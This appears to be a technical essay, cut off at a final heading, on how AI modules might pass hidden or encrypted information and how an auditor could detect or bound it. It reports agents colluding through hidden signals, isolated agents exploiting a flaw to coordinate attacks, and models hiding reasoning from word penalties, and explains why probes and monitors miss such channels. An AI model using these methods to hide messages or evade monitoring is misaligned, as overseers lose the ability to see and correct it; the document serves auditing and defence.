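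Experiments confirm that short parities are easy to learn. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained many kinds of network to find a parity of two, three or four bits among 10, 20 or 30. In nearly every configuration, at least a fifth of the attempts succeeded within 100,000 steps, given a suitable learning rate. The number of steps needed to find a parity of k bits among n grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k. This is close to the best a statistical-query algorithm can do, although the growth became steeper for larger n.

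The error usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. Barak and colleagues showed that during the flat period the networks' weights moved steadily towards the right bits rather than at random, although this did not yet reduce the error. An auditor who stops training a probe because its accuracy has been at 50% for a long time may therefore stop too early.

XOR alone is not enough for the hospital's modules, which would also have to learn to compute a new mask for each patient.

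### Networks that learned to encrypt

Researchers have tried to make networks devise their own encryption since shortly after 2000, and a second wave of work began in 2016, according to the survey *Neural Networks-Based Cryptography* (2021). *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016) started the second wave by training three networks together. The sender received a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key. The receiver got the sender's output and the key, and the eavesdropper got only the output. The eavesdropper trained to reconstruct the message, while the other two learned to communicate without letting it succeed.

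The objective for the sender and receiver was the receiver's error plus a penalty of

((8 − e)/8)²,

where e is the number of bits the eavesdropper got wrong. The penalty is smallest when e is 8, which is what guessing would give. If the eavesdropper got all 16 bits wrong, it could flip its answers and get them all right.

Six of the 20 runs failed to reach the initial targets. In the other 14, the receiver made almost no errors. Abadi and Andersen then trained five new eavesdroppers from scratch against each finished code. The most successful eavesdropper against each code got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with an average of 6.1. A run counted as a success if the receiver was still accurate and the eavesdropper got at least six bits wrong, and ten of the 20 met this standard.

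None of these codes would pass an information audit. With 6.1 wrong bits out of 16, the eavesdropper got about 62% of the bits right, and even against the best code it got 56% right. A probe tested on 10,000 records would easily detect a difference from chance that large. The form of the penalty helps explain the leak. When the eavesdropper gets seven bits wrong, the penalty is only 1/64, so the sender gains little by hiding the rest.

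In the one code that Abadi and Andersen examined, changing a single key bit typically caused large changes in three to six of the 16 output numbers, so the networks had not learned plain XOR. The researchers also tried public-key encryption, with much less success. In most runs, a new eavesdropper could read the messages nearly as well as the receiver. One run resisted five new eavesdroppers, but the protection disappeared when the sender and receiver trained further.

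In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) used a much simpler network to make its learned code readable. They represented 0 as an angle of zero and 1 as a half turn. Adding angles then works like XOR, since two half turns return to zero. They varied the adversary, the network that tries to break the code during training, and counted how often training produced a true one-time pad.

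| Adversary during training | Runs | Runs with error-free communication | One-time pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reconstructs the message from the sender's output | 60 | 49 | 4 |
| Chooses two messages and guesses which one the sender encrypted | 60 | 59 | 58 |

With no adversary, none of the codes was secure. The example Coutinho and colleagues give rearranged the message bits and ignored the key. With the ordinary adversary, the networks often used the same key bit for two message bits, which reveals whether those two bits match. As with the matching coin flips, this did not help the adversary, because its score depended on guessing individual bits.

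The adversary that chose its own messages could exploit such leaks, so the networks had to eliminate them. Even so, the 58 successes are weak evidence about the hospital, because the network's design made XOR the natural thing to learn and each message came with a fresh key as long as the message. Coutinho and colleagues left open whether a network could learn a secure code in which a short key protects a very long message, which two modules with fixed weights would need.

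Other learned schemes have done badly against human cryptanalysts. In 2002, a team including Ido Kanter proposed that two networks could agree on a key by training on each other's outputs. An eavesdropper with an identical network almost never caught up with them, so the scheme seemed secure. Adi Shamir and co-authors broke it in three ways the same year, as Coutinho and colleagues recount. The failure of one type of network to break a code is therefore weak evidence that the code is strong. Xiong, Cai and colleagues, in *Towards Neural Network-based Communication System*, later found weaknesses in Abadi and Andersen's design, although their attacks mostly made the receiver accept altered content and did not reveal messages.

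### Why one-bit networks learned to send nothing

*Scales of AI Covert Communication* (Ding, Engels and Yang, MIT, 2025) tested the smallest possible case. The sender received one message bit and one key bit and had to output one bit. The receiver got this output and the key, and the adversary got only the output. The sender and receiver trained to minimise the receiver's error rate minus the adversary's.

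The ideal solution is XOR. The receiver is then always right and the adversary is wrong half the time, so the objective is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Instead, the sender often learned to output 0 whatever the message and key were. Both the receiver and adversary then had to guess, so the objective was 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Ding and colleagues saw similar results with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

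Much of the difficulty comes from the objective. If the sender copies the message openly, a well-trained adversary recovers it as well as the receiver does, and the score is 0 − 0 = 0. If the sender switches to XOR before the receiver has learned to decode it, the receiver and the adversary both perform at chance, and the score is again 0. Using the key doesn't improve the score until both the sender and the receiver use it.

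When Ding and colleagues set either the sender or the receiver to compute XOR from the start, the other learned to match it. So the networks could learn the operation but had trouble finding it together. The researchers blame the competition with the adversary and the rounding of every output to 0 or 1, which makes the error change in jumps instead of smoothly. Abadi and Andersen's messages consisted of unrounded numbers, which may be one reason half of their runs succeeded. The hospital's vector also consists of unrounded numbers.

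### What the training objective rewards

The hospital's modules are trained to predict readmissions, with no objective for secrecy. Transmitting the identifier can reduce their error on returning patients, but encrypting it cannot reduce that error further. Encryption would also require 96 more bits for the nonce and neurons in both modules for the mask. Copying the identifier into the trailing digits achieves the same result more simply, and the hidden channels that researchers have found in trained networks are generally readable. This is consistent with Coutinho and colleagues' experiment, in which the networks learned to communicate in all 30 runs without an adversary but never learned to encrypt.

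Training could produce such an encoding if developers add the audit to it. A common method, adversarial removal, trains an adversary to predict the secret from the message and penalises the sender whenever the adversary succeeds. The developers want the sender to drop the information, but the sender can satisfy the objective just as well by encoding it in a form that this adversary cannot decode.

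Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on Twitter messages. One network turned each message into a vector, and a second used the vector to predict either the message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same vector. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, so the vectors appeared to no longer contain the demographic information.

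Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a fresh probe with exactly the same design as the adversary.

| Main task and attribute | Fresh probe, no removal | Fresh probe, after adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

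The training removed some of the information, but the fresh probe still recovered the attributes more often than chance in every case. For race and sentiment, it did even better on messages not used in training, reaching 59.7%. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of several adversaries reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Restarting the adversary periodically during training did no better than these methods.

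The adversary probably failed because the first network changed the vector whenever the adversary learned to read it. The fresh probe had an easier task because the vector no longer changed. These results give no evidence of a keyed code, since a probe of the same design could read the information after ordinary training. But they show that a network can defeat the particular test it trains against while still passing on the information the test is supposed to detect.

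An auditor should therefore keep some probes out of training. An audit run only after training does not push the modules toward hidden encodings. But if developers adjust and retrain a system until it passes, the audit influences which encodings survive. This effect is much weaker than that of a penalty at every training step, because the audit provides no gradient for updating the weights.

### How strong would a home-made code be?

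A code that evades audits must be simple enough for gradient descent to find, yet too complicated for a probe that also trains by gradient descent. Ordinary random-number generators show how much complexity such probes can handle. Many programs use these generators for games and simulations, where the numbers only need to look irregular. One of the oldest types, the linear congruential generator, computes each number from the last:

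xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + c (mod m),

where "mod m" means taking the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a start at 1 gives 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. The numbers jump around, but they alternate between odd and even, so their last bit is completely predictable.

Two modules might develop a generator like this to produce masks, and a trained network could learn to predict its output. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers could continue sequences from such generators even when the values of a and c were absent from training. This worked for m up to 2³² when m was fixed throughout, and up to 2¹⁶ when m was also new. When m was new, the networks first estimated it from the sequence, then used its prime factors to predict the next numbers.

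Transformers also learned to predict more complicated generators. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) tested them on permuted congruential generators, which scramble the output of the simpler type with shifts, rotations and XORs. The transformers predicted these generators even when each output was cut to a single bit, and in some cases that no published classical attack covers. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on the Mersenne Twister, another widely used generator, with outputs reduced to 8, 12 or 16 bits.

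These successes do not extend to real ciphers. Tao and Barkeshli found that the number of outputs a transformer needs grows in proportion to √m. If the trend continued to m = 2¹²⁸, it would need about 2⁶⁴ outputs, far more than anyone could collect. Networks have learned to tell the output of weakened ciphers from random data, sometimes better than a standard cryptanalytic method. However, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) notes that they need large training sets and that their success does not carry over to the full ciphers. An auditor's probes could therefore probably break a simple learned code but not one as strong as AES, though gradient descent is very unlikely to find a code that strong.

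Codes of intermediate strength are more worrying, because the receiver may have learned them in stages, while a probe has to learn the finished code all at once. Another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how much learning in stages can help. A network received several images, each of a line sloping up or down, and had to give the parity of the slopes. Training on the final answer alone became much slower as the number of images grew, until the network made no progress in 20,000 steps. When the training also included the slope in each image, 2,500 steps were enough.

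Suppose each mask bit in the hospital is the XOR of ten of the nonce's 96 bits, and the modules' weights determine which ten. There are about 1.1 × 10¹³ ways to choose them, so a new probe trained by gradient descent would have little chance of finding the right ten. But the modules might have started with one nonce bit and added the others one at a time, choosing among fewer than 96 candidates each time. If the receiver could already compute the previous mask, each addition might be about as easy to learn as a two-bit parity.

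This is less likely in practice for two reasons. First, training would have to push the modules to keep adding bits, and only an adversary or a repeated audit would do that. Second, an adversary trained alongside the modules would go through the same stages with the same messages as the receiver. It would lack the receiver's starting weights, and the sender would be adapting to the receiver and against the adversary, but the sender and receiver would not share a secret key like the one that protected Abadi and Andersen's messages.

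The auditor also has ways to attack such a code. If the code never made errors, the auditor could work out each set of ten bits from about 100 records by solving linear equations. If the developers saved copies of the sender during training, the auditor could train a probe on messages from each copy in turn, so that the probe learns in the same stages as the receiver. Agents that can write code, however, can use existing cryptography without learning it by gradient descent.

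## What hidden channels have trained networks produced, and how were they found?

Several trained networks have passed on information that their designers did not expect, usually without being instructed to hide it. In the best-documented cases, researchers noticed that a receiving network could do something its official input should not have allowed.

### A street map that contained a photograph

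In 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler examined a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate between two kinds of image. One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other did the reverse. Training rewarded the networks for recovering the original photograph after converting it to a map and back. It also penalized them if the map did not look like a real street map.

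A street map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph, but the reconstructed photographs contained details that the maps did not appear to show, such as a pattern of dark spots on a white roof. The first network had encoded these details in the maps as faint, rapidly varying changes in colour. Chu and his co-authors made the changes visible by raising a map's contrast. When they added a little noise to the map, the second network could no longer reconstruct the details.

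The map was the interface between the networks, and nobody asked them to hide a message in it. The training objective required the map to carry the whole photograph and to look ordinary, and a faint pattern satisfied both requirements. The pattern didn't depend on a secret key. Unlike the error-correcting codes of Christ and Gunn, it was fragile, because the networks hadn't been exposed to noise in training.

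### When a concept's number reveals more than the concept

Concept bottleneck models have the same kind of interface as the hospital's two modules, and researchers have studied their leakage more systematically than any other hidden channel. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores for it. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's number for it, and y the outcome that the model predicts. Concepts-task leakage measures how much more the number reveals about the outcome than the true concept does:

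CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

Interconcept leakage measures how much more two of the model's numbers reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

Suppose a patient returns to hospital if they have condition A, condition B or both, and that each condition independently affects half of all patients. The model outputs 0.9 for A when the patient has it. When the patient doesn't, the model outputs 0.3 if B is present and 0.1 if it is absent. Rounding these numbers predicts A with 100% accuracy, but any number above 0.2 also means the patient will return.

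The outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true value of A provides 0.31 bits of information about it, while the model's number for A provides all 0.81, so the concepts-task leakage for A is 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62. If the model writes a plain 0 or 1 for B, the two numbers share 0.5 bits, although A and B are unrelated. The interconcept leakage is then 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41.

Training can produce this code because the code reduces the error on the outcome without increasing the error on the concept. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when training put less weight on getting the concepts right, and when the model could use a richer representation than the yes-or-no labels it was learning. Increasing the weight on the concepts reduced the leakage but never eliminated it in models that learned the concepts and the outcome together.

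Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal hidden channels. In one comparison, two models both identified the concepts with 100% accuracy and scored almost identically on the main task. Parisini and colleagues then replaced the models' concept values with the true ones. One model did as well as a predictor trained on true values, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than such a predictor because it had relied on information that the true values did not contain.

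### A near-zero score from a model that ignored its concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for four types of concept model. The models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two fictional kinds, using body features such as head and foot shape as concepts. Each pair of scores comes from a single training run.

| Model | What it uses to represent the concepts | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
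|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | One probability per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | One vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | A random vector per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | One encoding of the image, shared with the main task | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model appears to have almost no leakage, but the scores measure leakage only through its concept values. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the model predicts the kind of robot from its encoding of the image and uses the concepts only after someone corrects one. Its concept values can therefore be free of extra information, because all of that information reaches the ordinary predictions through the image encoding.

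The researchers found this by replacing each model's answers about the concepts with the same answers rounded to yes or no. Rounding didn't change any concept's yes-or-no value, so a model that relied only on those values should have lost no accuracy. The energy-based model became 6 percentage points less accurate on the robots for which answers were rounded. When automated tools had chosen or labelled the concepts, it lost 40 to 45 points.

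With the concept list used for the table, the standard bottleneck lost nothing in the same test, although its concepts-task leakage was about 30 times higher. Its final predictor was trained on true yes-or-no values and apparently did not use the extra information. An auditor who ranked these two models by leakage score would therefore be wrong about which one based its predictions on the concepts.

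In the hospital, a near-zero score for the eight numbers would be equally uninformative if the receiver could also see part of the patient record. The auditor first has to establish that information from the record reaches the receiver only through the eight numbers.

A probe can miss unencrypted information in the embedding model's vectors. Four in ten test robots had a type of foot that was absent from training, and no concept on the list described it. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on robots with these new feet, and it was at least 99% accurate at telling from the vectors whether a foot was pointed. A probe trained on familiar feet was 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the information in both cases, but the second probe had learned from the wrong examples.

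Leakage can also account for much of a model's accuracy on real data. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two bottleneck models to identify 25 species of bird, one using concepts labelled by people and the other using concepts labelled by an AI system. Giving each model the true value of every concept raised the first model's accuracy from 40% to 71% but lowered the second's from 85% to 45%. These figures come from one training run.

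### How the choice of estimator changes the result

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different definition of leakage, which considers all the concepts together:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

This measure is the information that the model's numbers provide about the outcome once the true concepts are known. In the example with conditions A and B, it is zero because the true conditions already determine whether the patient returns, even though the number for A contains more information than its label suggests. The scores of Parisini and colleagues detect a number that encodes information about another concept, while this measure detects information about the outcome that is missing from the whole list of concepts, such as an identifier that lets the receiver look up past outcomes.

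Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage as the difference between the losses of two classifiers, one given only the true concepts and the other also given the model's numbers. They tested this estimate with three kinds of classifier on artificial data in which they could set the leakage to any of 30 levels.

XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, tracked changes in the true leakage most reliably. A simple neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise but became erratic when there was more. A random forest, which averages many separately built trees, gave small estimates that barely changed with the true leakage. Some estimates were negative, although leakage itself cannot be.

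An auditor using a random forest could therefore have concluded that the data leaked little, although they were designed to leak a lot. A better classifier was enough to detect the leakage because the data were not encrypted, but it would not be enough against a keyed encoding.

### Is all leakage bad?

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it can be benign. In tests on pictures of birds, shortening the list of concepts did the most harm to models trained to restrict leakage. A model without leakage also can't fully explain the right answer if the list omits something important.

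The proposal is to allow extra information but train the model to perform well even when a person supplies all the concepts. Corrections should then remain useful even though the numbers carry more information than their labels describe. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable when the data change and can make a model more likely to use misleading shortcuts.

Some designs put the extra information in a separate side channel, a few unlabelled numbers next to the concepts. The hospital's auditor would then know where to look for unlisted medical information. But unlabelled numbers have no expected values, so they would also be the easiest place to hide an encrypted identifier.

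### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The closest known case to a channel that needs a key is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and co-authors reported in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls. They then had the teacher generate thousands of number sequences, removed any that did not fit a strict format, and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

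Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the teacher had learned to give malicious answers, some of its students began to give them too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It also disappeared when the researchers put the sequences in a model's prompt instead of training it on them.

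A short calculation explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then trains to imitate the teacher's output on some input. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the output changes with each weight. The two outputs differ by about JΔ_T, so a training step with learning rate α changes the student's weights by about

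Δ_S = α JᵀJ Δ_T.

The overlap between the two changes is therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = α |JΔ_T|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was relative to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its own J replaces one of the two in the calculation, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

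Nobody instructed the teacher model to hide anything, and the numbers do not contain a message in the usual sense. The starting weights are a little like a key, because the same data strongly affect a student that shares them but have little effect on one that does not. But the weights offer no cryptographic protection, because anyone with the starting model can train a copy on the data and see what changes. The researchers found the effect this way.

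The channel is also too slow for the hospital's purposes. It transferred a general tendency over thousands of examples, whereas the sender would have to transmit a different 128-bit identifier for every patient.

### Language models that encode text

Training can also lead a language model to disguise its written reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that models penalised for using particular words replaced them with others and still solved the task in the same way. As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the penalty applied to only one sign of the unwanted information, so the models could still express it in other ways.

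In other studies, researchers ask a model to hide something, so the results show what the model can do, not what training produces on its own. *NEST* (February 2026) found that the leading models could manage only the simplest hidden codes in their reasoning, such as acrostics, on toy counting tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result is no longer a reliable guide to their limits. In an October 2026 study, models asked to hide text in images used codes that other models could read without a key at least 39 times out of 50.

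Language models can use stronger codes if they have tools. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites work from June 2026 in which models with access to a coding environment implemented secure steganography.

A channel can also go unnoticed because nobody is watching it. Rose and colleagues describe a recent security incident in which AI agents that were supposed to be isolated exploited a software flaw to set up channels between themselves, which they used to coordinate attacks on another organisation. An audit of the official interface would have missed these channels even if every message was in plain English, just as leakage scores missed the energy-based model's route around its concepts.

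### Reading the agents instead of their messages

The activations of models that write and read an innocent-looking message may still look unusual. Rose and colleagues tested this with groups of four language-model agents, and told two of them to collude in some runs. They trained a simple probe to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones by their activations, then combined the evidence from the whole group in five ways. Some methods were based on one agent having a very high score or on a gap between two pairs of agents. Another compared the agents' activations with one another without using the probe's scores.

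The training data came from 50 scenarios in which a committee discussed a decision and voted, and the researchers tested each detector on subject areas absent from its training data. They then applied the detectors without further training to six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and writing news stories. In a final test, two of the agents playing blackjack privately agreed on a code, and one then used ordinary table talk to tell the other how favourable the remaining cards were. The pair invented a new code for each of the 20 games.

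The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five methods. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for new kinds of task cover all six kinds for the first three models but only three for GPT-OSS-20B, which produced no usable colluding runs in the other three.

| Model | Committee decisions | New kinds of task | Hidden signals in blackjack |
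|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 (three kinds) | 0.40–0.99 |

For every model, at least one method that used the activations detected the hidden signals almost perfectly. Language models that read only the table talk could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of this kind of code. When Claude Sonnet was shown examples from the committee scenarios instead, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

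However, no single method was best everywhere, and an auditor would not know in advance which to trust. With GPT-OSS, results ranged from near-perfect detection of the hidden signals to below chance, depending on the method. The new kinds of task were also much harder than one would expect from the averages. With Llama, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs at a 1% false alarm rate.

It is also unclear how much the probes detected the hidden code itself, because they may have detected the effects of the colluding agents' instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording of their scenarios. They also trained a probe to distinguish two random groups of honest agents, and it did no better than chance. This result makes it unlikely that the probes relied on accidental differences between agents, but it can't separate the effect of using a code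 from that of being told to collude.

Results without such instructions were weaker. In another set of experiments, pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug kept them from exchanging enough information to do so. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent still approved the other's work in a way the researchers counted as collusion. The best of the five methods scored 0.73 on these rounds, and three did about as well as chance. The agents mentioned coordination in their written explanations in only two of the 229 rounds, although Rose and colleagues note that some agents may simply have shown poor judgement.

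Two modules that developed a code in training would have no instruction to collude, so their auditor should expect results closer to these than to those from the blackjack games. The auditor would also need examples of both colluding and honest modules to train the probe, and the hospital has only one pair of modules.

### No known case combines training with a pseudorandom code

None of these channels that arose from ordinary training has been shown to produce pseudorandom messages. Increasing the contrast made the CycleGAN's pattern visible, and ordinary classifiers could extract the extra information in concept models. Subliminal learning depends on shared weights, but nobody has shown that its number sequences would pass every efficient test. Where hidden messages have had cryptographic protection, people designed the cipher, even if an AI agent used it. In laboratory attempts to train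 networks to encrypt messages, researchers supplied a key and rewarded secrecy, but the most realistic of these attempts still leaked information.

The lack of reported pseudorandom encodings in trained networks is weaker evidence of their rarity than it appears, because researchers can report only the channels they find. Raising the contrast, training a probe or estimating leakage would all fail to detect such an encoding, so researchers would have classified a system that contained one as clean and not reported it. The better reason to think these encodings are rare is that gradient descent has great difficulty learning ciphers, and learning one usually wouldn't reduce the training loss.

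The selection effect is smaller when someone studies the receiver. Chu et al. could see from the reconstructed photographs that the maps must contain hidden information. Cloud et al. discovered subliminal learning from the student models' answers. An encrypted identifier would likewise be detectable from the receiver's better predictions for returning patients, but a hospital that measured only overall accuracy would probably miss it.

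## Can an auditor limit hidden information without decoding it?

An auditor can limit how much information a message carries by limiting how many different messages the receiver can get. Suppose the hospital rounds each of the eight scores to one of sixteen fixed values before the receiver sees them. Only 16⁸, or 2³², score vectors are possible, so the message can carry at most 32 bits about anything. A key shared between the modules and the receiver does not raise this limit, because it changes what each vector means but not how many vectors there are.

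In symbols, if Z has at most 2ᵇ possible values, then

I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ b.

An auditor only needs to know the interface to show that a message carries at most b bits. This limit holds even when encryption hides the pattern that the auditor would have to find to show that the message carries information.

The 32-bit limit rules out sending a whole 128-bit identifier in one vector, but a vector could still identify a patient, because the receiver only has to distinguish between the patients in its training data. For 100,000 patients, 17 bits would be enough. An auditor should therefore compare the limit with the number of bits needed to distinguish the patients on file, not with the length of the identifier.

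### Adding noise

Rounding is one way to shrink an interface, and adding random noise is another. Let S be one of the sender's numbers, with average square P (the signal power). A component outside both modules adds Gaussian noise N with variance s², and the receiver gets Z = S + N. Once S is known, the only uncertainty left in Z is the noise, so

I(S;Z) = h(Z) − h(N),

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. For the noise, it is ½ log₂(2πe s²). The average square of Z is P + s², and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given average square, so h(Z) is at most ½ log₂(2πe(P + s²)). Subtracting gives ½ log₂(1 + P/s²). For d numbers with independent noise, the limit is

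(d/2) log₂(1 + P/s²).

With 16 numbers and a signal-to-noise ratio P/s² of 3, the limit is 8 × log₂ 4 = 16 bits. The same vector takes up 512 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. The hospital's eight numbers could carry at most 8 bits at this ratio. Christ and Gunn's codes can get a hidden message through noise, but no code can exceed the limit given by the formula.

The limit depends partly on the signal power P, which the modules must not control. A sender that made its 16 numbers ten times larger would raise P a hundredfold and the limit to 66 bits. A fixed component should therefore clip every number to a set range before adding the noise. Clipping also stops a sender from sending a very strong signal for a few patients while staying quiet for most others to keep the average power low.

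The noise must also be truly random and be added after the sender has finished. Otherwise, a receiver who knew the seed used to generate the noise could subtract it, or a sender who could predict the noise could choose its numbers to compensate.

Noise also damages the medical scores. At a ratio of 3, each number carries at most one bit, barely enough to distinguish "high" from "low". A sixteen-step score needs four bits, which requires a ratio of at least 255. At that ratio, the eight numbers could again carry 32 bits.

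### Calculating a tighter limit

The formula assumes that the sender makes the best possible use of its power. An auditor who can run the sender may be able to calculate a lower limit from what it actually does. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, review the standard method, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. The auditor picks any fixed reference distribution q(z) and calculates

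I(X;Z) ≤ E_x[D(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))].

Here p(z|x) is the distribution of noisy vectors for a given input x, D is the relative entropy that Cachin used to define secure steganography, and E_x is the average over inputs. The right-hand side would equal the mutual information if the auditor used the overall distribution of vectors, p(z), as the reference. Using q instead adds exactly D(p(z) ‖ q(z)), which is never negative, so a badly chosen reference can make the limit too high but never too low. *A Geometric Lens on Physics-Aligned Data Compression* (2026) gives a short proof and extends the limit to anything a receiver computes from the vector, since processing cannot add information.

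Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the reference is a Gaussian with variance 4. If the sender's numbers have an average square of 3, the limit is 1 bit per number, as before. If their average square is 1, the limit falls to 0.64 bits per number, or about 10 bits for 16 numbers. In that case, a reference with variance 2 would give the lowest limit, 0.5 bits per number.

In the hospital example, x is the whole patient record, including the identifier. If the sender draws its own nonces, the auditor can include them in x too. Encrypting the identifier does not lower the result, because the result depends on how far each record moves the vector from the centre of the reference, not on whether anyone can interpret the movement.

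Poole and colleagues note that the method requires p(z|x), the distribution of the vector z given the record x, to be known. With independent Gaussian noise, the auditor can find the distribution's centre by running the sender on the record. Without noise, each record gives one exact vector, so the divergence from any smooth reference distribution is infinite and the limit is useless.

Knowing p(z|x) also lets the auditor use the contrastive estimators that failed against encryption earlier. Poole and colleagues show that the best critic is log p(z|x), so the auditor doesn't have to train one. The estimator then uses the sender's own encoder, including any key in it. The batch size still limits the estimate, and the estimate also includes the medical information that the vector is supposed to carry.

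Developers can use the upper limit as a training penalty. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) does this to make agents send each other compact messages. Unlike adversarial removal, this method does not reward the sender for scrambling the information, because it penalizes scrambled bits as much as plain ones, and including a nonce adds to the penalty.

### Why normal-looking messages prove little

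Most monitoring compares messages with what an honest sender would produce, without restricting the channel. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this comparison can establish. In their example, an AI assistant on someone's device can read private files and delegates a task to an agent in the cloud. An auditor sees every message and knows the exact distribution of honest messages, but does not know which private record corresponds to each one.

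Suppose the private information is a fair bit, and honest messages are A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time. If the message is independent of the bit, it reveals nothing. The following joint distribution gives A and B the same frequencies but reveals as much as possible:

| Private bit | Message A | Message B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
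| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The bit has an entropy of 1 bit, the message 0.918 bits and the whole table 1.459 bits, so the mutual information is 0.459 bits. Mixing this table with the independent one can give any value between 0 and 0.459 bits. The auditor therefore knows only that the leakage is in this range, however many messages they examine. In general, the maximum leakage comes from a minimum-entropy coupling, the joint distribution with the lowest entropy for the given marginals.

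The limit for several messages can exceed the sum of their individual limits. For two independent rounds with a limit of 0.459 bits each, the sum is 0.918 bits. The true maximum is 1.099 bits if the sender must send the first message before seeing the second private bit, and 1.394 bits if it sees both bits in advance.

An auditor generally can't determine how much private information messages leak by checking that the task still works. Pandey and colleagues describe two senders whose messages have the same distribution for every task and lead to the same actions, although one reveals 5 bits of its private state and the other reveals 4. They prove that this kind of audit establishes the total leakage only if each task completely determines either the honest message or the remaining private information.

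The hospital's auditor is better off because its records pair each vector with an identifier. With unlimited data and computing power, the auditor could use these pairs to calculate the mutual information between the two exactly. The auditor still could not tell what the receiver learns if the sender and receiver share fresh random key bits for each message, as with a one-time pad.

Pandey and colleagues tested these limits with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model read synthetic incident records and wrote short reports, and a fixed program used each report to choose one of 16 routes. Each record also contained administrative details that were irrelevant to the route, and the researchers treated one bit of these details as private.

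A leaking sender made the private bit recoverable in all 8,192 test rounds. Its reports led to the correct route 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender. General-purpose monitors did no better than chance. A monitor that used information about how the leak worked scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.540 on groups of 16 from another sender that stayed closer to the honest distribution, although the bit was still recoverable 97.7% of the time.

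Even the honest model stated at least one administrative detail in 18.8% of its messages, although the researchers had told it to leave these details out.

### Rewriting messages in a standard form

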